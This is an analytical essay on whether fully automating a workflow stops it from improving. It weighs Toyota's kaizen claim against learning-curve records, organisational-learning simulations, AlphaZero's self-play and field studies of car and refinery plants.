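# Does Removing People from a Workflow Stop It from Improving?

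## What the question asks, and what would answer it

Toyota holds that machines cannot improve a production process without people. In its description of its production system, Toyota writes that machines, robots and software "can't evolve any further on their own", however good they become, and that "only humans can implement kaizen". Kaizen is the practice of continuously making small improvements to how work is done, many of which come from the people who do the work.

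The claim matters whenever someone considers taking people out of a workflow, meaning a repeated sequence of steps that turns inputs into a product, a trade, a test result or a research finding. If Toyota is right, a workflow will improve little after a company fully automates it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that handed its AI safety research to AI agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results) would stop improving its methods for keeping AI systems safe.

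### One stoppage on an assembly line

*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) describes Laura Wilshire, a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, who pulled a cord because something was wrong with a seatbelt fitting on a Camry. In the passage quoted by Lean Blog (2007), a site about Toyota-style manufacturing, her team saw why the fitting had not screwed in properly and fixed the problem.

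The cord works a signal called an andon. At Toyota's British plant, as Toyota UK explains, a pull lights up the workstation's number on a large board, and the team leader goes there. The line keeps running to the end of the current job and stops there only if the problem persists. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's reason for the delay, which is to give the supervisor time to solve the problem first. The supervisor has little time, since Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, puts the job cycle at about a minute at NUMMI, the California plant that Toyota and General Motors opened together in 1984. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, quotes NUMMI's head of manufacturing, Gary Convis, who estimated about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stopped line per shift.

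The cord applies a principle Toyota calls jidoka, in which a machine or a worker stops the process when something is abnormal so that someone can remove the cause. The principle is older than the car company. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota group, built a power loom that stopped itself when a thread broke. Toyota later put andon lamps on automated machining lines too, where a yellow light came on if a part failed to move through its section. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) takes this from a book by Takehiko Harada, who explained that yellow meant the machine needed help.

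### Four steps and three roles

A repaired Camry is not yet an improved process. If the team fixes the fitting and goes back to work, the same fault can turn up on the next car. Improvement takes more:

1. Notice an anomaly, an event that does not fit what someone or something expected, whether or not any existing measure records it.
2. Find its cause.
3. Change the process so that the cause goes away.
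4. Make the change permanent, so that the next shift and next year's recruits also work the new way.

Wilshire took the first step, and her team took at least part of the second. For a fault like hers, the third and fourth might produce a tool that spares workers from having to remember the lesson, like the electric screwdriver in Toyota's online plant tour, which has an attached check for loose screws and a red lamp that warns the worker.

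Others divide the sequence differently. NUMMI taught its workers six steps, from "identify the problem" to "evaluate the solution", and *The Road to "Root Cause"* (MacDuffie, 1997) followed problem definition, analysis and the generation of solutions at three car plants. The four-step version separates noticing a problem and making the fix permanent from the other steps, which is useful here because machines took on parts of both long ago. NUMMI made fixes permanent in large part through what it called standardized work. A team timed its members, agreed on the best way to do a job and wrote it down, and everyone did the job that way until the team changed it.

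The sequence can break at any point, even when people are present throughout. Bob Silva, a team leader at NUMMI and a critic of its management, told Adler that supervisors had begun to run over and pull the cord again to restart the line, sometimes without staying to learn why the worker had pulled it. Adler's later interviews suggest that this was temporary. Shook saw a worse case in 1995 at an American-owned plant outside Detroit. A worker attached the wrong part and realised it at once, but had no practical way to report it. There was no cord and no team leader nearby, only a red button 30 paces away that would have shut down the whole line and brought an unwelcome supervisor, so he did nothing.

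People in a workflow can hold three roles: an operator does the work, a monitor watches a machine do it, and an improver changes how it is done. One person may hold all three, as Wilshire's colleagues partly did, but different people can also hold them. General Motors' old factory on the NUMMI site employed 82 industrial engineers to design other people's jobs, while NUMMI had no engineers in charge of methods and left that work to the teams.

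Toyota has been taking people off monitoring work for a century. It says jidoka exists partly "to eliminate the need for people to be simply watching over machines". One person could mind several of the 1924 automatic looms because each stopped by itself when certain things went wrong. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* adds that this frees operators for tasks that call for skill and judgement. So Toyota gives the watching to machines wherever it can, along with much of the operating, but keeps the people who improve the work.

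*Developing People Not Robots Through Karakuri* (Savas, 2018) describes a device at the company's Kyushu plant that automates a small part of an operator's job. A parts container sits on a trapdoor, tied by a string to a partly filled water bottle. When the container is empty, the bottle drops, the trapdoor opens, the container slides away and a full one takes its place, so the operator no longer has to take down empties. The device came out of a programme in which team leaders and operators build such things themselves from levers, pulleys and weights, and may not use robotics, hydraulics or compressed air.

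In Harada's account, the team leader should be looking into the causes of earlier calls while the andon is quiet. To anyone who counts only cars, the leader seems idle, and giving them a production job looks like an obvious saving. If that happens, the line loses its improver, even though nobody decided to remove one and the headcount is the same.

A harder problem is that the roles of operator and improver may depend on each other. Ted Holman, a team leader in NUMMI's body shop, argued that only the person doing a job sees all the small details that determine whether a new method will work, such as the height of the stock or where the hoses run. If Holman is right in general, improvers at a company that removes its operators will eventually have less information to work with. Toyota is concerned enough about this to keep some production lines manual.

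### Level and rate

A workflow has a level of performance, which is how good its results are now, and a rate of improvement, which is how fast they get better, over time or with each doubling of output. Adler's interviews include an example of both. Bill Borton, who managed NUMMI's stamping department, said that its best line made 240 pieces an hour in 1985 and close to 400 two years later, and he credited over 90% of the gain to training and workers' suggestions. His estimate is good enough for some arithmetic, but it comes from a young plant, where easy gains were probably still available, and there was no matching line without suggestions to compare it with.

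Suppose that in 1985 someone had offered Borton an automatic line that made 300 pieces an hour and would never get faster. At first it would have made 60 more pieces an hour than the staffed line. But the staffed line was gaining about 80 a year, so it would have caught up in hourly output after about nine months and in total output after about eighteen. In general, if automation raises the level of output by *d* but lowers the yearly gain by *g*, and gains are steady, automation leads in level for *d*/*g* years and in total output for twice as long.

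By the same formula, a lower rate of improvement sometimes hardly matters. A machine that delivers twenty years' worth of improvement on its first day is a good purchase even if it never gets better, and a workflow already close to its physical limits has little room to improve anyway. *g* could also be negative, because an automated workflow might improve faster than the one it replaced.

Most arguments about automation concern only the current level of performance, such as whether the machine is faster, cheaper or more accurate than the person this year. Even defenders of Toyota's view argue this way. Savas concludes that Toyota was "winning the argument" against Tesla's heavily automated factory, citing a quality award that Toyota's Kyushu plant won two years running and Tesla's production troubles at the time. This evidence shows how well the two factories were doing in 2018, but not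 how fast either was improving.

### Two answers

Toyota's answer is that improvement needs people, because a machine can do only what someone has already worked out and has no source of new ideas. Before Toyota automates a job, it wants people to do the job thoroughly by hand, remove the waste and learn to tell normal from abnormal. It then builds what they have learned into equipment. A company presentation, Toyota (2018), gives the example of a calligraphy robot, which writes a character beautifully only if the person teaching it has studied calligraphy. The argument is strongest on the first of the four steps, because a sensor detects only the departures from normal that someone thought to define. Toyoda's loom, for example, stopped when a thread broke but would not have stopped for an ugly pattern.

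The rival answer is that improvement needs the four steps, but people don't have to be the ones who do them. Toyota's history lends this some support. A machine could detect one kind of anomaly in 1896, and a screwdriver that checks for loose screws can keep a change in place without anyone having to remember it. In Toyota's examples people still find the causes and devise the changes, but that may reflect only what machines could do at the time. A closed loop, in which a program measures results and changes the process with no person in between, might do all four steps. Toyota says that humans will be the ones to think of further improvements, but it says in the same statement that it is digitally analysing the skills of its craftspeople and looking into automating them.

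Both answers predict that a carelessly automated workflow will stop improving, so a robot line that has stopped improving is poor evidence for either. They disagree about a workflow that has no people but still has something performing all four steps. Toyota's answer implies that such a workflow will stop improving, while the rival answer implies that it will keep improving.

Each side can also explain away results that go against it. After any failure, someone who believes in the four steps can say that one was missing, and after any success, someone who believes in people can point to the programmer who wrote the optimiser. A fair test therefore requires deciding beforehand who counts as part of the workflow, what counts as having done a step, and how long the improvement must last. The most plausible form of Toyota's claim is probably narrower than the company's wording. It is that people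 are needed for the anomalies that nobody foresaw and no instrument records. That can be true of some workflows and not others, and it can stop being true as machines change.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models and simulations can show that removing people would slow improvement under certain assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on. Whether any real factory meets those assumptions has to be checked separately. Production statistics are the most direct measure of the rate of improvement, since they track output, cost or defects over years. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because a plant that automates usually changes its products, staff and suppliers at about the same time.

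Counts of andon cord pulls can also mislead. Schifferes reported that Georgetown's workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice, and attributed Ford's low figure to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Convis, at NUMMI, treated a falling number of pulls as a sign of rising quality. Either interpretation can be correct, because few pulls may mean that little is going wrong or that nobody is reporting it, and the count alone doesn't show which.

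Telling the two apart takes an observer on the shop floor. Field studies provide one, and can record who noticed the fault, who found the cause and whether the process changed afterwards. But they cover few cases, and Adler wrote of NUMMI that "a single case can neither prove nor disprove a theory". Company histories cover longer periods and sometimes describe a firm that automated, regretted it and brought people back. However, these histories usually come from the firm or its admirers, and firms that were happy with automation have less to write about.

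A natural experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. In one, people leave a workflow for reasons unrelated to how well it was improving, and researchers compare it with a similar workflow that kept its people. The conclusion depends on how similar the two workflows really were. Controlled trials remove that doubt by randomly assigning people or machines to the same task, but most are short. A trial that lasts an afternoon can measure the level of performance precisely and still miss the rate of improvement. In such a trial at Borton's stamping shop, the machine would have looked better.

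## What theory and simulations predict

### Correcting errors and changing the standard

In a 1978 book on how organisations learn, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways of dealing with an error. In single-loop learning, a person or device compares results with a fixed standard and corrects the difference. In double-loop learning, the learner questions the standard itself and may change it. Argyris (1982) compared single-loop learning to an ordinary thermostat, which switches the heating on whenever the room is colder than the setting. A thermostat capable of double-loop learning would assess whether the setting was right.

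The electric screwdriver in Toyota's plant tour works in a single loop when it checks for loose screws. If every screw were tight and the dashboard still rattled, somebody would have to work out that checking tightness was wrong, or at least not enough. In these terms, Toyota claims that machines can do single-loop learning but that double-loop learning needs people.

Argyris thought most organisations suppress double-loop inquiry, often without realising it. He expected an organisation to correct an error if it could do so without questioning its objectives or anyone's competence and loyalty. If the objectives needed re-examining, or someone was going to get into trouble, he thought the error would be much harder even to identify. So even a fully staffed workflow may be limited to single-loop learning.

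### A metric that improves after the product has stopped improving

A small calculation shows how a closed loop can stall. Suppose a factory's product has 120 defects per 1,000 units. Its sensors detect 100 of them, and the other 20 are of a kind nobody has thought to measure. An optimiser whose metric counts only the detected defects halves them every month but does not reduce the others. After *t* months the total is 100/2^*t* + 20, which approaches 20.

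| Month | Measured defects | All defects | Fall in metric that month | Fall in all defects that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | | |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 50% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 50% | 7% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 20.02 | 50% | 0.1% |

After six months the metric has fallen 98%, but the total number of defects has fallen only 82% and can never go below 20. Judged by the metric alone, the process is still improving as fast as it did in the first month.

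Suppose that at the end of month six, the other kind of defect is detected, either by a worker or by a program that compares customer returns with the sensor records. If the optimiser then halves both kinds each month, after six more months there are about 0.3 defects per 1,000 units instead of 20. The result is the same whether a person or a program made the discovery. A staffed factory would also stall at 20 if its people looked only at the sensor readings.

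In this example, the unmeasured defects stay the same. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a modelling paper on how organisations of people and AI agents revise their own workflows, describes a situation in which they could increase. A team checks half of its cases and never looks at the other half, and the error rate in both halves is 20%. After the team changes its workflow, the error rate among the checked cases falls to 10%. The rate among the unchecked cases could also fall to 10%, or it could rise to 50%, which would bring the overall rate to 30%. The team's records would be identical either way.

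No method of reading those records can distinguish the two worlds. If a method gives the answer "this change helped" with probability *q*, it does so in both worlds, so it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* in the good world and *q* in the bad one. These error probabilities always add up to one, however clever the reader is and whether or not the reader is human. Checking a random sample of the neglected cases would solve the problem if the checker could recognise the error, which is difficult when the kind of defect is unforeseen.

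### March's model of fast and slow learners

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described a trade-off between exploration (search, experiment, play) and exploitation (refinement, efficiency, execution). Exploration takes effort that may yield nothing, while exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to drift towards exploitation. It can become so good at an inferior method that it never properly tests a better one.

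March built a simulation to examine the trade-off. Reality is a list of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which may be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion, and at the start these beliefs are random. The organisation also has a code, its official view of the same 30 facts, which begins blank. Two things then happen in every period:

- Wherever the code has a view and a person disagrees with it, the person adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁.
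- The organisation picks out the people whose beliefs match reality better than the code does, and moves the code towards their majority view. A second parameter, *p*₂, sets how quickly.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. The beliefs always converged and then stopped changing, so any mistakes that everyone shared became permanent. Final knowledge was highest by far when people adopted the code slowly and the organisation revised it quickly. The code is usually more accurate than the average person, so each individual gains by adopting it at once. But the organisation can improve the code only by learning from people who disagree with it, and when everyone conforms quickly, that disagreement disappears before the organisation has learned from it.

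March's model gives limited support for keeping people. A company that replaced 50 workers with 50 copies of one program would have no disagreement to learn from. But 50 programs with different starting beliefs would do exactly as well as March's 50 people, because the model represents people only as lists of numbers. The model also assumes that the organisation can tell whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. In the factory with 20 unmeasured defects, a worker who knew about them might look no better informed than anyone else.

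### Adding machines that learn

Two groups of researchers have studied what happens to this kind of learning when some of the learners are machines, and they reached different conclusions. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, expected that a company that makes many decisions with machine learning would end up with fewer different ways of working, and that its staff would know less about why those ways work. *In the News and Trending* (Balasubramanian, 2024) illustrates the argument with a company that receives 100 job applications. A statistical model trained on past decisions picks the best five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern. The worry applies mainly to a single model that is trained on the company's own history and decides alone. Balasubramanian acknowledges that the research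 did not consider generative AI and that algorithms may come to absorb more human experience.

The other group's simulation gave a more favourable result for machines. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarises a 2021 study, by Sturm and seven colleagues, that added machine learners to March's model. *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Zhang, 2023), which builds on the same work, explains that the machines take in knowledge from people, learn independently, and continuously add what they have learned to the organisation's stock of knowledge.

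The 2021 simulations varied how capable the machines were initially, how intensively people readjusted them, whether the people were explorers or exploiters, and how turbulent the environment was. Machines that were good learners from the start reduced the need for people to explore, which is roughly the opposite of what Balasubramanian and colleagues feared. People still mattered in two situations. To reach a high level of knowledge, the organisation needed people to put at least a moderate effort into readjusting the machines. In a turbulent environment, it needed people who kept exploring and a quick way to turn the beliefs of the best-informed among them into official knowledge. Capable machines helped meet this second need, and they helped more as turbulence increased.

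When the machines were capable and the people were explorers, the benefit of human readjustment rose and then fell as people did more of it. This is likely because explorers in March's model hold on to unusual beliefs, many of them wrong, and constant readjustment introduces those errors into a machine that was doing well.

Sturm concludes that organisations should never take people entirely "out of the loop". The simulations don't fully support this, because they varied how much people readjusted the machines but did not compare this with readjustment by another program. They do show that an organisation of this kind needs something to correct its learners from outside, which matches the four-step answer.

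The same dissertation describes a real trading desk where the division was easier to see. A learning program chose among 22 trading algorithms that the traders had selected, using four market variables that they had defined. It could become very good within those limits, but it could not add a 23rd algorithm or a fifth variable. The traders used a wider range of algorithms, and the program's recommendations changed when it learned from their trades. The desk's overall results improved after it began showing traders the program's recommendations, although the traders and the program performed about equally well on average. This was a before-and-after comparison over 96 trading days at one firm, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

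### What an organisation remembers about its own workflows

Turbulence also causes problems for memory, because evidence about what used to work can delay the discovery of what works now. Wang simulated this with an organisation that handles two equally common types of task and chooses among three workflows over 48 rounds. The standard workflow gets 20% of each type wrong, and a broad workflow gets 16% wrong. A specialised workflow gets 8% of the first type wrong but 46% of the second, or 27% overall. A team that tested only the first type would choose the specialised workflow, and its measured error rate would fall even though its overall error rate rose.

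In the main comparison, the organisation tested both types equally, and Wang varied whether it discarded all evidence after each round, kept the last eight rounds, or kept everything. The score was net value per task, where a completed task adds 1, an error subtracts 3, and the cost of testing is deducted. While the three workflows' error rates stayed the same, keeping everything scored clearly higher than discarding it, at 0.480 against 0.452.

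Wang then changed the conditions halfway through the simulation, so that the specialised workflow got only 8% of either type wrong and became the best choice. Over the last eight rounds, the organisation that kept everything scored 0.483, because the broad workflow's earlier good results still outweighed the recent evidence. The organisation that kept eight rounds scored 0.722, and the one that kept nothing scored 0.712. People or AI agents can fill any of the roles in this simulation, so an experienced team attached to its old methods would make the same mistake as a program with unlimited memory.

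One version of the simulation allowed a limited form of double-loop learning. A review board could replace the procedure that the organisation used to test its workflows, choosing from three ready-made options. When the organisation had an eight-round memory, this seemed to add 0.0061 to the score. But the board's trials also produced extra evidence at useful moments. When Wang gave an organisation with a fixed procedure the same trials and data, the advantage shrank to 0.0019, too small to distinguish from zero, so much of the apparent gain from better judgement came from better evidence. Replacing the procedure had a clearer benefit when the organisation kept all its evidence and the world changed, but it lowered the score when the organisation kept none. The experiment didn't test what inventing a new measure would be worth, since the board could only choose among existing procedures and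 the overall goal stayed fixed.

The paper's other simulation gives a more specific reason to keep people. An AI agent proposes an answer and three other agents review it. Each is right 90% of the time when judging alone, but on one task in ten their judgments are linked, so they are either all right or all wrong. If the reviewers never copy the proposer, the majority is wrong 3.5% of the time. If each reviewer copies with probability 0.8, the majority is wrong 9.6% of the time, but the share of unanimous votes rises from 69% to 91%. Anyone judging the system by how often the agents agree would therefore think it had improved. Having the reviewers commit to an answer before they see the proposal brings the error rate back to 3.5%.

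That remedy works less well if the agents tend to make the same mistakes anyway. In one comparison, Wang assumed that people are wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as the agents, and cost four times as much. When the agents' private errors were independent, the most accurate arrangement within the budget used no people. When the agents always made the same errors, the most accurate arrangement had a person propose, an agent review blind, and a second person settle disagreements. People helped in that case because Wang assumed their errors were independent of each other's and of the agents'. That assumption is uncertain when people have been working with the same tools and reading the same AI output.

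An organisation is sometimes better off with a workflow that has stopped improving, because gathering evidence also takes resources. In five of six simulated environments, an organisation that kept studying its own review process made fewer errors than one with a fixed blind review, but ended up worse off overall because the resources it spent on studying outweighed the gains.

### When it pays to let human skill run down

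People who monitor a machine face a different problem, because they lose the practice that keeps them competent. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) drew on 52 papers about how people work with automation. They list the loss of process knowledge through inactivity among automation's long-term effects, and say that no theory yet explains the different effects of process automation.

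Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, provide a theory of one such effect. An organisation has to catch errors of a known kind. It has an automatic checker that sometimes goes out of service, and staff who can find errors without it. Staff skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The evidence available about any case is a sum,

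*E* = 0.25 + *K* + *G*,

where 0.25 is what people without special training can see, *K* is what the staff's skill adds and *G* is what the checker adds. If the organisation tolerates false alarms on 5% of sound cases, it catches a share Φ(√*E* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The shape of that curve drives the result. Take staff with a skill of 0.48. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), one extra unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64%. With a strong checker (*G* = 16), the same unit raises it from 99.3% to 99.5%. Skill costs the same in both cases, so an organisation that minimises its total costs buys less of it when the checker is good. In an illustration with invented but consistent numbers, Gan and Gan calculated where this leads after a long period without a breakdown:

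| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught after 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The managers in this model are careful and foresee the loss of skill, and their organisation bears the full consequences of every error it misses. On average they are right, since over a long run of good and bad periods the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During breakdowns, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other.

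An organisation that wants to catch at least half of all errors at every moment has to make that a separate requirement. Meeting it adds about 15% to costs with the strong checker and nothing with either of the other two, because the staff are then already skilled enough. Planning to retrain people after a breakdown is no substitute. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to take effect, the staff must start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the skill they will need.

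The result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable by giving experts more to interpret, so a better tool could justify more training. Practice may also require fewer resources than in the illustration, or skill may last longer. Measured losses of skill among doctors who use AI are consistent with the model but don't show that its mechanism caused them.

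Gan and Gan's model covers a known kind of error and a breakdown that everybody recognises, so it applies to monitors and leaves out the discovery of new problems. It may still matter for improvers. If Ted Holman at NUMMI was right that only the person doing a job sees its small details, an organisation that sensibly cuts manual practice to zero also loses people who might have noticed unmeasured defects. Its average error rate would not show this loss.

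### Self-play: improvement with no people in the loop

Programs that learn by playing against themselves have already shown that a closed loop can keep improving without people. AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games to study, and it began by moving at random.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, uses a neural network to estimate who will win from a given position and to propose promising moves. A search procedure uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After playing whole games this way, the program adjusts the network so that its suggestions better match the moves the search selected and its forecasts better match how the games ended. The improved network then makes the next search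 stronger. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

The program carries out all four steps of improvement. A game that ends differently from the forecast is an anomaly, and the training calculation identifies which of the network's internal settings contributed to the bad forecast. The program changes those settings and keeps them for the next game. To add variety, its designers also put random noise into the search so that it would sometimes try moves it rated poorly, which is what March calls exploration.

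AlphaZero is a counterexample to the literal version of Toyota's claim, that machines cannot get any better on their own. It improved without anyone noticing its mistakes or suggesting moves. People did design the network and the search, and AlphaZero never improved its own training method. But a defense of the claim based on these facts would be about the people who set up the workflow rather than the workflow itself.

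Board games meet three conditions that few other workflows meet. Their rules are exact and don't change, so a reversal like the one in Wang's simulation can't happen. They also have a perfect simulator, because a chess game played inside a computer is a real chess game. AlphaZero could quickly play tens of millions of games, and what it learned still applied in a match. Finally, the score is unambiguous and winning is the only aim, so there are no unmeasured defects and no need for double-loop learning.

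Toyota's line at Georgetown does not fully meet any of these conditions. Car models and suppliers change. A simulation of a seatbelt fitting may leave out a worn tool or a badly placed hose, and a defect count includes only the kinds of defect someone has thought to track.

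## Production records from factories

Manufacturers have tracked their own improvement for about a century, and their records offer some evidence on whether factories improve more slowly when machines do more of the work. The practice began in the American aircraft industry. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) credits the first observation to the commander of an Ohio air base in 1925. Later studies of aircraft assembly found that the fourth plane of a type took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

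### How steep the curve is

Engineers call this pattern a learning curve and write it as

*y* = *aQ*^(−*b*),

where *Q* is the number of units made so far, *y* is the labour that the latest unit took, *a* is the labour that the first one took, and *b* determines how fast the labour falls. Doubling *Q* multiplies *y* by 2^(−*b*), however large *Q* already is. On an 80% curve 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* = 0.322.

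Hirschmann gave typical slopes for work with different mixtures of hand assembly and machining. The other figures in this table follow from the formula:

| Share of labour in assembly | Curve | *b* | Labour per unit after output rises a hundredfold | Rise in output that halves labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 0.322 | 23% of starting level | 9-fold |
| 50% | 85% | 0.234 | 34% | 19-fold |
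| 25% | 90% | 0.152 | 50% | 96-fold |

An operation that is mostly machine work needs about ten times as much additional experience to halve its labour as one that is mostly assembly. Hirschmann's explanation was "the fewer the people, the less the capacity for learning", which is close to Toyota's claim.

These figures don't cover a factory without people, though. The machine work in them is the labour of men running machine tools, and a line with no direct labour has no labour hours to reduce. If the pattern continued linearly, an operation with no assembly would follow a 95% curve, and a hundredfold rise in output would still cut its labour to 71% of the starting level. Three round numbers are weak evidence for extrapolation, but nothing in them suggests that improvement falls to zero.

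A factory with a flatter curve can still improve faster per year, because the formula relates labour to doublings of output, not to time. Two doublings on a 90% curve reduce labour to 81% of its starting level, about as much as one doubling on an 80% curve. So if automation lets a factory complete its doublings a little more than twice as fast, it improves faster per year even though each doubling reduces labour by less.

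The same arithmetic can make a mature factory appear to have stopped improving. At constant annual output, the first doubling of cumulative output after year one takes a year, the next takes two and the one after that four. In Hirschmann's records of maintenance work in oil refining, labour hours seemed to level off by 1956, but the 1958 figure was back on the old trend.

### Oil refineries, where few people work

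Hirschmann chose oil refining as a hard case. Refineries consist mostly of heavy equipment that runs automatically, and experienced users of learning curves expected the curves to be of little use there. He looked at fluid catalytic cracking units, which break heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Since these units need little direct labour, he measured how many days one unit took to process 100,000 barrels. As the unit's cumulative throughput grew, that time fell along a curve of about 90%.

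Other units had also improved. One that was eighteen months old ran at about 116% of its design capacity, and a four-year-old one at about 125%. Hirschmann attributed this to engineers removing bottlenecks. Designers give critical equipment a safety margin, so much of a new unit can run faster than its official rating, but a few parts without a margin hold it back. When engineers remove one of these bottlenecks, output jumps to the limit set by the next one. Progress slows as a unit ages because fewer bottlenecks remain and each takes more money and ingenuity to remove.

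The cracking units had few operators, but they also had engineers and other staff specialists working to improve them. Hirschmann counted these specialists as part of the group that learns, and thought managers were wrong to treat technical progress as separate from learning. His refinery evidence suggests that a workflow with few operators can keep improving, though more slowly per doubling of cumulative output, as long as someone is looking for the next bottleneck. But the 90% curve comes from a single unit, and Hirschmann did not separate the effect of the engineers' ideas from the effect of the money their companies spent carrying them out.

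In another of his cases, a company's new machine at first produced less than half its rated output, then reached its rating after about four weeks. The company was about to stop trying to improve it when a consultant noticed that the gains were still following a learning curve. The company kept its engineers on the machine, and within four months output was three times the rating.

Having more people to make improvements doesn't always help, however. At an aircraft company whose costs weren't falling as expected, the general manager found that whenever the government required a design change, the plant's engineers added several changes of their own. He transferred 15% of the design and tool engineers to another contract, and later made two more such transfers. The extra changes became less frequent and costs began to fall along the expected curve.

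An accident in a wrench factory also supports Toyota's argument. A new man on the evening shift had been tinkering with the furnace temperature in an automatic forging operation, and the wrenches began to vary in size. The investigator who found the cause noticed that some of the results were good. The steel could be forged much hotter than the specification allowed, and hotter wrenches shrink more as they cool, which makes up for a die that has worn too large. The company made its new dies smaller and raised the temperature as they wore, and each die then made three times as many wrenches.

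A controller that kept the furnace at the specified temperature would never have produced this anomaly. A program that tried temperatures at random, much as AlphaZero tried moves it rated poorly, might have produced it, and would have detected the benefit if its metric was wrenches per die. But someone also had to redesign the die, which a program controlling only the furnace could not have done.

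### Where a car plant keeps what it learns

Hirschmann lacked detailed records for most of his curves. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses a year of such records from one assembly plant, provided by an unnamed carmaker. The records cover several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars, along with workers' absences and later warranty claims. The plant had just redesigned its car, rearranged its line and switched to working in teams, so there was a lot to learn. Its equipment then stayed essentially the same all year, which makes new machinery an unlikely explanation for the gains.

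In mid-August the cars had about 70 defects each. Levitt and colleagues write in their introduction that defects fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, but their detailed results show a fall of 70%, to about 20 per car. Their fitted curve implies a fall of about 75%, because defects drop by about 19% with each doubling of output and output rose a hundredfold over those weeks. By the end of the production year, the cars had around 10 defects each.

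Inspectors also examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day, and the fault scores they gave fell by about 70% over the first eight to ten weeks, with the most serious faults declining fastest. This makes it less likely that recorded defects fell only because workers had stopped reporting them, a problem that also makes andon pulls hard to interpret.

Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had only watched the first shift for a week to prepare. Their defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the start and averaged 5–10% lower over the year. If the knowledge had been held only by the first shift's workers, the new shift should have started at about 70 defects per car. The new workers were probably also less experienced. Syverson told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that shift assignments depended largely on seniority and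 that most experienced workers chose the first shift.

Absences had little effect either. Levitt and colleagues estimate that 10% more absences in a department raised its defects by about 1.5%. The same workstations tended to cause trouble on both shifts, although different people worked at them. In the first third of the year, the worst fifth of the stations accounted for about 90% of all defects. This suggests the defects came largely from the stations' setup or the parts that reached them.

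The plant had a routine for turning workers' experience into changes on the line. Each team was responsible for several consecutive operations and wrote any problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers discussed the list with the team and decided what they could fix at a reasonable cost. They might move the tools at a workstation or regroup a sequence of operations. When the second shift started, the line already included these changes.

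The workers found problems, but much of the resulting knowledge stayed in the plant itself. This fits the four-step account of improvement well, since the whiteboard served the first step and the altered workstation the last. A company could therefore lose experienced operators without immediately losing the knowledge they had contributed.

The absence figures are weaker evidence for running the plant without operators. When one worker was absent, the rest of the team was still there to notice problems and write them down. The figures show that the plant didn't depend much on any particular worker being there on a given day. Testing whether it needed people at all would require removing the team and the whiteboard for months.

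It is also unclear how many of the problems needed people to notice them. The factory's information system could read the torque of a wrench directly and alert workers to defects. Levitt and colleagues describe the whiteboards as consistent with their results, but they did not count how many fixes began on the whiteboards and how many with the system's records. Such a count would test Toyota's claim more directly than the learning curve does.

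The knowledge stored in the plant was also specific to the product. The second version of the car started with a high defect rate and took four weeks to match the first. A third version still had about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, while the other two had about eight. Launching the third version also raised defects on the first by almost 30%, probably because the people who solved problems were busy with the new one. A company that built its workers' lessons into the line and then dismissed the workers might therefore notice little difference until it introduced the next model.

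### What else bends the curve

Mishina found a similar pattern in Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in *Learning by New Experiences*. The five airframes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. The workers did not become more experienced over this time. Many of the craftsmen who built the early versions had enlisted or become supervisors, and Boeing hired whomever it could find. The number of women it employed rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant reached its best performance, many of its workers had been in a factory for only a year or two.

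Mishina concluded that the learning was in the production system. Parts fitted better, so workers spent less time reworking them, and subassemblies moved on only when the next section had room. An airframe spent about a month and a half in the plant in late 1942 and about half a month in 1944. Boeing needed many more people to organise this, and the purchasing staff who tracked outside parts grew from six to 130.

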